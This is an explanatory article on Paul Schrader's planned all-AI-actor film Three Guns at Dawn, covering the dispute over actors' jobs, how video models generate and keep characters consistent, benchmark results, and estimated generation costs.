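# Paul Schrader's plan for a film with only AI actors

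## What Schrader announced in September 2026

Paul Schrader is an American screenwriter and film director who wrote *Taxi Driver* (1976) and wrote and directed *First Reformed* (2017). In September 2026, aged 80, he said that his next crime film, *Three Guns at Dawn*, would have AI-generated characters in place of actors. When an interviewer asked about the jobs at stake, he replied that they were already gone and that nobody could stop AI. The film does not exist yet. The dispute is about whether a film needs human actors, how many of them will keep finding work, and whether unions, lawmakers or audiences have any say.

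Schrader grew up in Grand Rapids, Michigan, among Dutch Calvinists who forbade films, and he came to cinema against his family's wishes. According to Singh's *Paul Schrader, the Man Who Wrote Taxi Driver, Asked AI to Write Like Him*, he took a bus downtown to sneak into a theatre. He began directing with *Blue Collar* in 1978 and later made *American Gigolo* and *Mishima*. According to AnOther's *Paul Schrader on Master Gardener*, he struggled to find money for many of his projects through the 1990s and 2000s, until *First Reformed* revived his reputation. He has worked steadily since, mostly on films about solitary men with something to atone for.

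Schrader went to the Venice Film Festival in the first week of September 2026 to promote his latest film, *The Basics of Philosophy*, about a teacher at a small Midwestern college who is writing a book on Spinoza. La Biennale di Venezia's listing for the film shows it out of competition, with eight human actors in the main cast, led by Jack Huston and Sofia Boutella. While promoting it, Schrader began talking about his plan for a film with only AI actors.

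### The announcement

Schrader announced the plan in an interview with The Hollywood Reporter, a trade publication. The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader says he's ready to make an all-AI-"actor" movie*, published on September 4, quotes the interview. Schrader described a noir (a dark crime story in which nobody is innocent) about three brothers: a corrupt cop, a drug dealer and a serial killer. The film would be "built around AI-generated human prototypes rather than name actors." He said of AI's effect on employment, "Those jobs are gone, babe," and added, "You can scream 'Stop AI' all you want, but you can't stop it."

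"Human prototypes" is Schrader's own phrase, not an industry term. He seems to mean AI actors, characters on screen whose faces, bodies and performances come from an AI model and who do not represent any real person. They are made with generative AI, which is software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, pictures, sound or video and produces new material of the same kind on request. A video model is a generative model that produces moving pictures, often with sound, from a written description, a still image or another video.

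How much of *Three Guns at Dawn* would come out of such a model is less clear than the headlines suggested. Taken literally, Schrader's sentence covers only the performers, and it contrasts them only with "name actors", the ones whose names help to sell a film. Reporters read it in at least three ways:

- Film Stories' *"AI came along, and I didn't need Black actors" says Paul Schrader* has him filling the three leading roles with AI actors, which would leave room for humans in the smaller parts.
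- The Playlist's *Paul Schrader Reveals 'Three Guns At Dawn' Will Be Made Entirely With AI* (2026) has every character AI-generated.
- The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader just going to let AI do his racist movie*, citing a second Playlist interview, has AI generating the entire film.

Gizmodo's *Paul Schrader Would Rather Use AI Than Just Not Be Racist* refers only to a film made with AI actors. How much of the film Schrader generates will affect how many jobs it provides. He would still need a camera crew, sets, lights and probably a supporting cast if he generated only the brothers, but almost none of these if he generated every frame. He has called it an "AI project" and an "AI film", but neither phrase makes clear which he plans to do.

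In that second Playlist interview, published on September 6, Schrader was a little gentler about the people affected. He said that some say it's coming and some say it's here, and that he could understand why they were upset. He added, "Musicians are getting hit first. Then actors." This was milder than his claim days earlier, since it doesn't necessarily mean that actors have already lost their jobs.

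### The script since 2023

*Three Guns at Dawn* predates the plan to make it with AI. In December 2023, Schrader told the French newspaper Le Monde, "I wrote it during the strike," according to The Playlist. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, had stopped work that May, and SAG-AFTRA (the Screen Actors Guild-American Federation of Television and Radio Artists), the main union of screen actors in the United States, followed in July. Generative AI was a core issue in both strikes, according to a Duke University overview of AI in the film industry. The writers settled in September and the actors in November.

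The dates don't quite fit, but Schrader most likely had a version of the script to show before the writers' strike and kept working on it afterwards. New York magazine's *37 Minutes With Paul Schrader* (2023), published in an April issue, describes a video call in which he tried to persuade Antoine Fuqua, the director of *Training Day*, to sign on to the script. Ruimy (2023), in *Paul Schrader Set to Shoot New Film About Dying Writer This Summer*, had reported this by April 7, more than three weeks before the strike began. Yet Schrader was still writing the script when AnOther interviewed him that spring.

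The plan for who would direct also changed. In April 2023 Schrader wanted Fuqua to direct, and he told AnOther that he would not do it himself. By December Fuqua had become the producer, had sold the script to Netflix and wanted Schrader to direct. Schrader was torn. The brothers were Black and lived in South Central Los Angeles, and he thought it might be more fitting to share the job with a Black filmmaker than for a white director to film their story alone.

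Schrader is the only source for the Netflix sale, though other outlets repeated his claim. The sale is plausible because Netflix had announced a first-look deal with Fuqua, which gave it the first chance to take on his projects. But Netflix does not appear to have announced the purchase, and Schrader has not explained in any published account what became of the sale. If Netflix did buy the script, someone had to buy it back or get permission to use it before anyone could turn it into an AI film.

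Fuqua later left, and Schrader told The Hollywood Reporter that he then "reconfigured" the project around AI. In The Playlist's *Paul Schrader Says He Turned To AI* (2026), he said the project had collapsed because Black actors turned down the roles, but he soon said instead that the problem was finding three stars big enough to raise the money. He may have had the idea for some time. In October 2025, according to The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader claims to have the "perfect script" for an AI-generated feature*, he said an unnamed script would suit an all-AI production.

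Schrader's description of the third brother has also changed. The character was a serial killer in every account from 2023, and still was when Schrader spoke to The Hollywood Reporter. In the Playlist interview, published two days after the A.V. Club's report, Schrader called him "a sexual criminal". Giacomazzo (2026), in *'Taxi Driver' Writer Paul Schrader Says AI Means He 'Didn't Need Black Actors'*, describes him as "a serial sex offender". Both versions come from Schrader, so the change is not a reporter's error. The character may be both things, or Schrader may have rewritten him. The rest of the premise is the same as in 2023. The brothers hate one another and spend the film trying to kill each other.

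Schrader's interest seems to have shifted from the story to the technology. In 2023 he told AnOther that the premise was the sort of idea so good that it "wants to go out and announce itself", and in the same conversation he listed AI among four new horsemen of the apocalypse. In September 2026, Giacomazzo reports, he told the magazine MovieMaker that he was making the film more because he was "fascinated by the technological possibilities" than for its story.

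### His other films

He told MovieMaker that the film was an experiment and that he was not giving up on actors. He had three projects without AI lined up, he said, and the first would start shooting in October. That count is hard to square with the list he had given a few days before. The A.V. Club, working from the Hollywood Reporter interview, named three films in all:

- *Non Compos Mentis*, an erotic thriller with human actors.
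- *The Doors of Perception*, which will include about 15 minutes of AI-generated drug visions, meant to convey the experience of taking ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic brew.
- *Three Guns at Dawn*.

Only *Non Compos Mentis* is plainly free of AI. Schrader may have been counting *The Doors of Perception* as a conventional film with some AI effects, which would be fair, but that still leaves one project unaccounted for. On either count, most of the films he intends to make use human actors.

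*Non Compos Mentis*, the film he expected to shoot in October, had already been delayed. At Cannes in May 2024, Schrader said he would shoot it that autumn and that his producer already had most of the money, according to Screen Daily. In early 2026 the shoot was expected to start in the spring, according to TBL Cinemas' *Liam Hemsworth Leads Star-Filled Erotic Thriller Movie From Paul Schrader*, with Hemsworth, Caleb Landry Jones, Sarah Pidgeon and Dianne Wiest in the cast. Pidgeon later dropped out. The A.V. Club's *Sam Worthington, Cara Delevingne to get sexy for Paul Schrader*, from September 16, reported that Worthington and Delevingne had joined Hemsworth, that Landry Jones was out, and that the shoot was planned for October in New York. No public report appears to have confirmed that it began, but film shoots often start without an announcement, so this is only weak evidence of another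 delay.

### Where *Three Guns at Dawn* stands

As of early December 2026, the film is still a plan. Schrader has not publicly named a video model or other tool, a company to generate the footage, or a producer to replace Fuqua. Nobody has published a budget, a start date, a distributor or an image from the film. Schrader told The Playlist "We're making them!" about his AI actors, which could mean that tests are under way or could just be enthusiasm.

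The most recent coverage does not supply the missing details. On November 21, the Guardian published an interview with Schrader, and the Greek magazine LiFO published *Ο Πολ Σρέιντερ ετοιμάζει νέα ταινία με AI* (2026), whose title translates as "Paul Schrader is preparing a new film with AI". He was still preparing it eleven weeks after Venice, which is not long for a film, and this one had already waited three years. It is still in preparation, so any claim about how *Three Guns at Dawn* will look, what it will cost or whom it will put out of work is a guess.

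### Three separate claims

Schrader's plan and his answer about jobs run together three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

One is that such a film can be made and that people will watch it. Someone has to get performances from a video model that stay coherent for a whole feature, and an audience has to care about three brothers whom nobody played. Screen Daily reported that Maggie Gyllenhaal used AI to turn Dakota Johnson into Marilyn Monroe for a short film that was playing at Venice, but discarded the result. "It fundamentally did not work," she said. Altering a real actor is a different task from inventing one, though, and a single failure is weak evidence of what other tools can do.

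Schrader also claimed that the jobs are already gone. This is bolder than the prediction by George Clooney, who, speaking alongside Gyllenhaal, expected AI to replace many people, crew members as well as actors. Because Schrader's claim is about the present, it can be checked against employment records. But actors also lose work when studios make fewer films or shoot them in other countries, so the records would support him only if they showed displacement, meaning the loss of paid work because AI does it instead.

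Schrader also claims that nobody can stop AI. He is probably right that nobody can make the technology go away, and few people in the film business are proposing that. Several directors of his standing are taking it up. Semafor's *Filmmakers tout AI's use in Hollywood at the other film festival* mentions Steven Soderbergh, who plans to use "a lot of AI" in a film about the Spanish-American War, and Scorsese, who in June became an adviser to the AI company Black Forest Labs. But unions, legislators and awards bodies can still try to keep AI out of a particular role, make a studio pay for using it, or deny the resulting film a prize, none of which requires halting AI elsewhere.

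Even if *Three Guns at Dawn* flops, studios could quietly replace background actors with AI-generated crowds. If it is a hit, contracts or audiences could still keep AI actors out of most other films.

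## What an AI actor is and how one is made

A character is an AI actor only if a model generates its face, body and performance, and nobody presents it as a real person. The best-known AI actor so far is Tilly Norwood. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) reports that the company Particle6 presented the character at the Zurich Film Festival in September 2025 and announced that talent agencies were already discussing representation. Within two days, SAG-AFTRA responded that Tilly Norwood was "a character generated by a computer program" and not an actor. The union has a point, since nobody is pretending to be someone else. But "AI actor" is the common term, and it is useful as long as it isn't taken to settle whether software can act. Union contracts and some laws instead use "synthetic performer", which they define in their own legal wording.

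Filmmakers put altered and artificial people on screen long before video models existed, but most of those people were not AI actors. They differ from AI actors in where the face, movement and voice come from.

| Kind of character | Face and body | Movement and expression | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actor | An AI model | An AI model | Usually an AI model |
| Digital replica | A real performer's likeness | Another actor, animators or software | The performer, an imitator or software |
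| Performance-capture character | Digital artists | A human actor | Usually the same actor |
| De-aged actor | The actor, with a younger face | The actor | The actor |
| Animated character with a human voice | Artists | Animators | A human actor |

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real, identifiable performer's face, body or voice. Peter Cushing died in 1994, but he appeared in *Rogue One* in 2016. The actor Guy Henry played the scenes, and artists put Cushing's face over his. Maggie Gyllenhaal's discarded Marilyn Monroe was also a replica.

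Performance capture puts an invented face on a real actor's performance. Cameras recorded Andy Serkis's movements as he played Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings*, and animators used the recordings to move a digital creature. De-aging changes less than this. Software made Robert De Niro's face look younger in *The Irishman*, where he plays the same man over several decades, but the performance is plainly his. For Woody in *Toy Story*, by contrast, Tom Hanks supplied the voice and animators worked out every movement by hand.

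AI can also alter a human performance without replacing it. *The Brutalist* has scenes in Hungarian, which neither Adrien Brody nor Felicity Jones speaks as a first language. *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026) describes how the film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, fed his own Hungarian speech into an AI model, which adjusted the two actors' accents. Audiences argued about whether that was fair, but Brody still won an Oscar for the role. He is not an AI actor, because he played the part himself on set.

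### Borderline cases

Schrader could already hire an unknown actor to play the corrupt cop in an empty room, film him on a phone, and have a video model turn the recording into a different man in a patrol car. *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出* (Yang, 2026), a report on the October launch of the Chinese video model Kling 4.0, lists a character's performance among the things a user can supply as a reference video. The cop's face would belong to no real person, but his pauses, glances and shrug would come from the hired actor, so this is a form of performance capture.

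Whether a character counts as an AI actor is a matter of degree. If the recording only determines where the cop walks, and the model generates his expressions, he is much closer to an AI actor. A reasonable test is whether his timing and expression would stay the same without the recording. This matters for the argument about jobs, because a film that records a person's performance to control a character has hired an actor, even if no viewer could recognise him.

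A generated face with a human voice is harder to classify. The arrangement resembles *Toy Story*, except that software replaces the animators. The voice is a large part of a performance, and when the filmmaker records it first, the lips, and often the rhythm of the head and hands, have to follow it. Under the strict definition, only the visible part is an AI actor. The clearest name is "an AI actor with a human voice," which credits the person for the voice and shows that software produced the rest.

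A video model could easily generate a face that looks like a star's by accident, even if nobody named him. Famous people appear in training footage far more than others do, so a request for a rugged leading man of 45 may well produce a face like one of theirs. The definition depends on whether anyone *presents* the character as a real person, so an accidental lookalike is still an AI actor. He becomes a digital replica if the filmmaker notices the likeness and uses it, for example by putting the face on a poster to hint at the star or by choosing a take because it will remind buyers of him. Uploading a photograph of the star also makes a digital replica, even if the prompt leaves out his name. The law may draw the line elsewhere, and a star who recognises himself is unlikely to care much whether the likeness was accidental.

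### How a video model makes a shot

A filmmaker might use a video model to generate a six-second shot of the cop in a parked car at night, listening on the phone while one of his brothers lies to him. Companies such as Google and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, don't publish the full design of their best models. But the models whose designs are public mostly work the same way, and the commercial ones are probably similar.

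The software first turns the filmmaker's material into numbers. A text encoder converts the written description, or prompt, into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to phrases with similar meanings, such as "patrol car" and "police cruiser". Another encoder does the same for reference images, such as a portrait of the cop and a photograph of the car. Seedance 2.5, a model introduced in July in ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips for one generation.

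Raw video is too large to work on directly. Six seconds at 24 frames a second is 144 frames, which at 1280 by 720 pixels contain almost 400 million colour values. So the model works on a compressed version of the clip. One common design merges every four frames into one, and every block of 8 by 8 pixels into a single cell of 16 numbers, which leaves about 8 million numbers.

The software starts with a block of that size filled with random numbers, which would look like television static if turned into pictures. A large neural network takes in the block together with the encoded prompt and references, and estimates how to make the block slightly less like noise and more like a clip that fits the description. The software makes that change and runs the network again, often several dozen times. The broad layout, such as a dark shape, a car window and a patch of light from the street, tends to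 settle early, before details like stubble and reflections appear.

The network works on the whole clip at once. At every step it relates each patch of the picture to patches elsewhere in the same frame and in earlier and later frames, which keeps the cop's tie the same colour from the first second to the sixth. If the model cleaned up each of the 144 frames separately, each would be a good picture, but the man would look slightly different from one to the next. Working on everything together also takes a lot of computation. When the network compares every patch with every other, a clip twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons, which is a big part of why nobody can type in a script and get back a 90-minute film.

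Finally, a decoder expands the compressed block into full frames. Many current models generate sound along with the picture, so the cop's breathing and the voice on the phone come with the image. If the filmmaker doesn't like the result, he can run the same prompt again from a different block of random numbers to get another take.

### The training rule

The network learns to remove noise by practising on real footage to which the software has added noise. In its simplest form the recipe for a practice example is

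x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·e

Here x_0 is a real clip from the training collection, in compressed form, and e is a block of random noise of the same size, which the software draws afresh each time. The number t, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise goes into the mixture x_t. The mixture is the clean clip at t = 0, half clip and half noise at t = 0.5, and pure noise at t = 1.

The network receives x_t, the value of t and an encoded description of the clip, and predicts e − x_0, the noise minus the clip. The software measures the error in each prediction and slightly adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous number of clips.

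The network predicts the difference e − x_0 because it gives the direction of the straight line that x_t follows from the clip to the noise as t increases. Subtracting t times the correctly predicted difference from x_t recovers the clip. For example, suppose one number in the block is 0.8 in the clip and −0.4 in the noise. When t is 0.5, the mixture is 0.2 and the correct prediction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting half of that prediction from the mixture gives 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8, which is the value in the original clip.

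To make a new shot, the software starts with pure noise at t = 1, with no original clip to recover, and moves towards t = 0 in small steps. At each step it subtracts the network's prediction multiplied by the size of the step. A single large step would produce a blur, because pure noise is compatible with many clips and the network's best guess is an average of them all, merging every man who might be sitting in that car. Each small step rules out some of the possibilities, so the guesses get sharper as the noise decreases.

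The network learns what footage matching a description tends to look like. Nothing in the rule refers to what the cop wants or what happened to him in the previous scene. To make him seem like a man who has known for ten years that his brother is a liar, the filmmaker has to get that into the prompt or the references, or find it by luck among the takes.

### Keeping the same face

A 90-minute film cut into six-second shots has 900 of them. Late-2026 models can make longer clips than the models of a year or two ago. Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0 both generate up to 30 seconds at a time, and Google's cheaper Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash generates 15, according to Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). Yang says users can extend a Kling 4.0 clip to as much as two minutes, and ByteDance says they can extend a Seedance 2.5 clip to several minutes. Even so, making a feature means joining hundreds of separately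 generated clips. Each one starts from new random noise, and the cop in shot 12 is linked to the cop in shot 700 only by what the filmmaker gives the model.

Small differences in a character's appearance add up from shot to shot. *GroundShot* (2026), a paper on keeping characters stable over many shots, observes that viewers compare each later appearance of a character with the first clear one, so a poor first appearance limits everything after it. The paper proposes generating the most useful shots first, regardless of story order, and keeping the good ones as references for the rest. Film crews have long shot out of order to save money, so this would be familiar to Schrader.

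Models also depict characters much less consistently as the gaps between their appearances grow, according to *EntityBench* (2026). It tests models on 140 episodes drawn from real films and series, 2,491 shots in all, with gaps of up to 48 shots. A system that stored checked reference pictures of each character before generating anything did best of the methods compared, with a very large effect size of 2.33 standard deviations. The longest episodes had only 50 shots, though, and one of the brothers in Schrader's film could easily be off screen for longer than that while the other two hunt each other.

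*PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It tested video systems on about 1,000 sequences averaging 5.3 shots each, and scored every system from 0 to 1 on qualities an editor would care about. The table gives some of the results for three systems, each working from a separate prompt for every shot. The test used Seedance 2.0, the version before ByteDance's current model.

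| What Wang, Chen and colleagues scored | Seedance 2.0 | LTX-2.3 | ShotStream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | 0.981 | 0.892 | 0.994 |
| Same identity from shot to shot | 0.673 | 0.572 | 0.548 |
| Natural facial expression | 0.907 | 0.758 | 0.677 |
| Coherent facial movement over time | 0.562 | 0.427 | 0.387 |
| Coherent emotional arc | 0.617 | 0.403 | 0.367 |
| Consistent screen direction | 0.818 | 0.683 | 0.692 |
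| Matching eyelines | 0.813 | 0.648 | 0.693 |
| Overall | 0.793 | 0.673 | 0.601 |

Each measure has its own scale, so a score of 0.673 does not mean that 67% of the shots had the right face, and comparisons between rows are rough. Comparisons between systems are safer. ShotStream had the best-looking pictures of any system given separate shot prompts, but one of the lowest overall scores. A trailer full of good-looking single shots is therefore poor evidence that its makers could produce a feature.

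In August, the month *PersonaShot* appeared, Xinhua (2026), in *融资密集落地 AI视频大模型竞速商业化*, quoted Fang Han, the head of the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, as saying that the industry had solved character consistency, long-form storytelling and visual continuity. He runs a platform for AI short dramas, serials in very short episodes that people mostly watch on their phones, and a face that looks consistent there may not look consistent in a cinema. He may also have been judging newer models than the ones Wang, Chen and colleagues tested. Most likely, a careful team with good reference pictures can now keep a face recognisable through a long story if it is willing to throw away a lot of takes, but the software is still far from doing this unaided.

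### Sets, speech and eyelines

The patrol car and the light in it also have to stay the same from shot to shot. In *PersonaShot*, Seedance 2.0 scored 0.762 for keeping the scene and visual style consistent and 0.928 for keeping track of the state of objects, such as whether a glass is still broken in the next shot. LTX-2.3 scored lower on object state, at 0.832. Building the set once as a 3D model can help. *Product Updates & Changelog* (2026), from the American video company Runway, describes a feature from October that lets users supply a 3D model, turn it to any angle and use that view as the reference for a shot. A filmmaker could give the video model views of the same car from the passenger side, the back seat and the street.

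For speech, the filmmaker can have the model generate voice and picture together, or make the voice first and have the model fit the lips to it. Both methods have improved a lot. Yang's *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成* (2026), from September, repeats the developer's claims of closer lip matching and support for many languages and accents, including British, American and Indian English. Runway now offers a tool that produces a whole conversation between several voices as one recording. These are the sellers' own descriptions, given without error rates.

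An actor in a conversation moves much more than the lips, even while sitting and listening. *LPM 1.0* (2026), which describes a model built specifically for characters in conversation, labels its movement data with 78 emotions, 18 states of gaze and tears, and 400 positions of the head. It also assesses whether the face and body fit the emotion and rhythm of the voice, and whether the mouth fits the words.

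When two characters talk, an editor usually cuts between separate shots of them, and two old rules keep the audience from getting lost. The camera should stay on one side of an imaginary line between the characters, so that the one facing left keeps facing left (the 180-degree rule). Each character should also look towards the other's position, which editors call matching eyelines. On a real set this mostly happens without extra work, because the two actors are in the same room, looking at each other. If the filmmaker generates the brothers, a cop and a drug dealer, in separate AI video clips, they never share a space, so their eyelines have to be matched through the prompts and references.

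Seedance 2.0 scored 0.818 and 0.813 on the two rules, well ahead of the other systems in the test. The eyeline score needs some caution. Wang, Chen and colleagues used software to judge the footage and compared its judgments with those of ten human experts on 25 sequences. When the experts preferred one sequence to another on eyelines, the software agreed with them 67% of the time, where chance agreement would be 50%.

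### Directing the performance

A director can steer an AI actor with words. *EmoTrace-Bench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well that works. The researchers wrote 448 prompts covering eight emotions, each in a weak and a strong version, and ran them through 12 video models to get 5,376 clips. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each clip showed the requested emotion and how strongly.

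The best models, Seedance 2.5 and Google's Veo 3.1, showed the right emotion in 87.0% and 84.8% of their clips, while the weakest did so in 49.3%. No model showed both the right emotion and the right intensity in more than 55.1% of clips. The hardest test used pairs of prompts that were identical except for the words about intensity, such as a frightened man and a slightly frightened one. The best model succeeded with 29.5% of the pairs and the worst with 10.3%. Models that failed very rarely reversed the two intensities, and much more often gave both clips the same one.

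This is a serious limitation for drama, which often depends on the difference between a man who is annoyed and one who is about to kill somebody. It is also predictable if training pulls a model towards the typical version of whatever the prompt describes, though Wang, Shi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The 12 models portrayed some emotions much better than others. Their average success rate was 85.9% for contentment but only 52.2% for anger, the lowest of the eight emotions. Seedance 2.5 got anger right 75.0% of the time and sadness 96.4%. The low scores for anger are a problem for Schrader because *Three Guns at Dawn* is about three men who hate one another.

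The experiment also gives some clues about how to write the prompt:

- Describing the character's reaction helped most. Adding one to a prompt that only described the scene raised the share of clips with the right emotion at the right strength by 45 percentage points on average.
- The face mattered more than the body. Adding a facial expression to a prompt about posture took the average from 40% to 64%, while adding posture to a prompt about the face took it from 57% to 64%.
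- Piling on detail did very little. Prompts with every kind of cue scored 64%, against 62% for prompts that simply named the emotion.
- With a character in the shot, describing how the place felt worked better (27%) than technical instructions about how to film it (13%).

The last one is a bit awkward for a director with Schrader's training, who might ask for a low angle and hard side light. But each condition had only 32 clips per model. Describing a reaction had a large effect, but most of the other differences were too uneven to be statistically significant for individual models.

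Gemini is a fairly reliable judge. On clips from a model that the researchers had not used to tune it, Gemini agreed with the reviewed human labels about the emotion 90.2% of the time, while the two human labellers agreed with each other 81.7% of the time in their first pass. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Kling, but Kling 3.0 finished in the middle with 73.2%, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Kling 4.0 came out too late for the test.

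Even a perfect score here would only cover single short clips. A film performance has to build across shots, and *PersonaShot* found the models weakest at this. They can produce a convincing look of dread but have much more trouble showing a man gradually come to feel it. Seedance 2.0 scored 0.907 for natural expression within its shots but 0.617 for an emotional arc that made sense across the sequence, and LTX-2.3 scored 0.758 and 0.403. The two measures use different scales, but that doesn't explain the whole gap.

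The other way to direct an AI actor is to have a person perform the part and let the model copy the performance. Kling 4.0's reference videos allow this, as does Kling 3.0 Motion Control, which Runway has offered since September. This avoids most of the difficulty with prompts, because a person can make small adjustments, such as acting slightly more frightened. But it also requires a human actor, which makes the result closer to performance capture. Schrader could avoid hiring anyone by playing all three brothers himself, but the film would still have a human actor.

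### Choosing and cutting

Because every run starts from different noise, making a film this way involves choosing among many clips. In *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*, the Chinese reviewer 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), who tested Kling 4.0 on the night it came out, describes the usual routine as generating a few seconds, choosing a few seconds and piecing the fragments together. The reviewer used tens of thousands of the service's credits in one evening. The results included a chase through a city in which a man knocks over a fruit stall and lands on a cardboard box, which crumples under him as it should. The reviewer is enthusiastic but warns that randomness never goes away, however strong the model.

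Thirty-second clips reduce the need to piece a scene together. A scene generated in one clip has the same car, cop and lighting throughout, with no joins to hide. But more can go wrong in a longer clip. If each six-second stretch independently had a 50% chance of being usable, all five stretches in a 30-second clip would be usable only about 3% of the time. The real odds are probably better, because a model that gets the face right at the start will tend to keep it right. Still, a filmmaker who needs a precise performance may prefer short shots and use long ones for scenes that depend on continuous movement.

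In the autumn, Runway added a draft mode for Seedance 2.5 that produces quick, low-resolution takes. The user picks one, and the software enhances it to 1080p or 4K. ByteDance advertises editing by timestamp, which would let a filmmaker fix the fourth second of a take and keep the rest. Runway's tools also work inside DaVinci Resolve, which many professional editors already use. Once the takes are there, the job is close to ordinary film editing, except that an editor who is missing a shot can generate one.

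### What the footage would cost

A 90-minute film made of six-second shots has 900 shots. If each shot takes eight attempts, that makes 7,200 clips and 43,200 seconds of video, or 12 hours. Google's published price for standard Veo 3.1, one of the two best models in the test of emotions, was $0.40 per second in August 2026. The price for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash is newer. It comes from AiSeek's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash extends video generation to 15 seconds* (2026) and is consistent with the 30% cut that Google announced in November.

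| Model and resolution | Price per second | 43,200 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1, 4K | $0.60 | $25,920 |
| Veo 3.1, 720p or 1080p | $0.40 | $17,280 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, 1080p | $0.12 | $5,184 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 720p | $0.07 | $3,024 |

Generating every frame of *Three Guns at Dawn* might cost Schrader about as much as a decent used car, or less. The figure of eight attempts is only a guess, and the cost estimates scale with it. If he stops at the first usable take, an average of eight attempts means that about one take in eight is usable. If only one in 50 is usable, because he is more selective or the scenes are harder, the 1080p bill for Veo 3.1 rises to $108,000, which is still very little for a feature film.

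Real productions seem to work on even less. In the Xinhua article, Cai Yiming, chief technology officer of a Chinese production company, says AI has cut the cost of making a short drama from 300,000 to 500,000 yuan down to 30,000 to 50,000 (about $4,000 to $7,000, at roughly seven yuan to the dollar). If such a drama ran for 90 minutes in total, $7,000 would buy a little over three attempts per shot from standard Veo 3.1 and leave nothing for staff. Producers on that budget must be using cheaper models, rejecting fewer clips, or both. Schrader presumably wants to be pickier, since he hopes to show his film to people who have seen *Taxi Driver*.

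The table covers only the cost of the footage. It leaves out the script, the design of the characters and sets, any human drivers or voices, and the repair of shots that are nearly right. It also excludes editing, music, sound mixing, colour grading, lawyers, insurance, distribution and marketing. Most films have these costs too, so using AI actors doesn't avoid them.

It also leaves out the time of the person generating the clips. If writing a prompt, waiting for the clip and judging it takes three minutes per attempt, 7,200 attempts take 360 hours, or nine working weeks. At $50 an hour, that comes to $18,000, slightly more than the cost of the 1080p footage from Veo 3.1.

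## Schrader's argument that AI can do an actor's work

Cheap footage helps Schrader only if AI characters can do what actors do, and he thinks they can. He came to this view publicly over more than three years, in Facebook posts, interviews and a conference speech, though most of what he tried with AI in that time was writing.

### From Richard Gere to ChatGPT

In one of his earliest known experiments with AI, Schrader typed "bald", "sick" and "Richard Gere" into an image generator on his phone. An interviewer describes watching him do it in RealClearBooks' *A Conversation With Paul Schrader* (May 2023). They both laughed at the result. The picture was a digital replica of Gere and probably also a casting idea, since Schrader was preparing *Oh, Canada*, in which Gere went on to play a dying filmmaker.

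Schrader did not treat Gere as interchangeable with other actors, though. According to Local 10's *Paul Schrader felt death closing in so he made a movie* (2024), Schrader had hesitated because Gere had developed mannerisms that made him uncomfortable as a director, and he was thinking more of Ethan Hawke and Oscar Isaac. But he liked the idea of a spiritual sequel to *American Gigolo*, the film that made Gere a star in 1980, and neither a script nor a newly invented face could supply that history.

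By January 2025, Schrader had moved on to ChatGPT. He sent it an old script and got notes back in five seconds. Stanton, writing for Fox News, quotes him saying that AI was "smarter than I am" and comparing himself to the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who realised in 1997 that the computer Deep Blue was going to beat him. Schrader then asked ChatGPT for an idea for a Paul Schrader film, and for ideas in the style of a dozen other directors, from Murnau to Tarantino. He called every idea good, original and fleshed out. When a follower asked whether he meant it, he answered "Very serious," according to JoBlo's *Paul Schrader supports writers using AI to get ideas*.

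Schrader most likely believes that AI can do an actor's work, because since his posts about it he has made the same case to magazines and to a hall full of film executives. It was still reasonable to ask whether he meant it. Berg, in *Cinema May Be Dying, But Shitposting is a Thriving New Artform*, treats the AI posts as provocations, like Schrader's insults about the second *Joker* film, and that could explain a post or two.

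### The argument from codes

In October 2025, Vanity Fair asked him about AI actors such as Tilly Norwood. His answer, which The A.V. Club quotes at length, is the closest he has come to a worked-out argument about acting. It goes roughly like this:

1. A writer conveys a character's reaction in a code, which is made of words.
2. An actor conveys the reaction in a different code. (Schrader didn't say what this one is made of, but presumably he meant the face, voice and body.)
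3. With AI, the filmmaker becomes "a pixelator", who can create the face and the emotion on it directly.
4. So AI is "just a tool", and the filmmaker shapes a reaction with it much as a novelist does with words.

This would understandably appeal to a writer who directs. Normally he writes a reaction in his code and gives it to an actor, who turns it into theirs, and the pixelator removes that step. The argument also doesn't require software to feel anything, since audiences cry at *Toy Story* without supposing that Woody has feelings.

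The first premise is true, but a writer's code leaves a lot out. In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman distinguished a play's dialogue from its stage directions. Dialogue works a little like a musical score, because an actor either speaks the written words or doesn't. Stage directions are much looser. If Schrader writes that the cop listens to his brother lie, thousands of performances would fit. The cop could look at the phone or away from it, and he could wait two seconds or six before answering.

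A novelist can leave all of that open because readers don't need to know exactly what the cop's mouth is doing, but a face on screen has a definite expression in every frame. Somebody or something has to decide thousands of details that the writer never considered. The comparison with a novelist fails here because an actor usually supplies those details.

### What an actor adds

The second premise makes acting sound like translating a written reaction into a facial expression. Schrader's most famous film, *Taxi Driver*, is a good counterexample, because Robert De Niro added something that wasn't in the script. By Schrader's own account, he wrote only that Travis Bickle talks to himself in the mirror, and De Niro came up with the film's best-known line, "You talkin' to me?", on the set.

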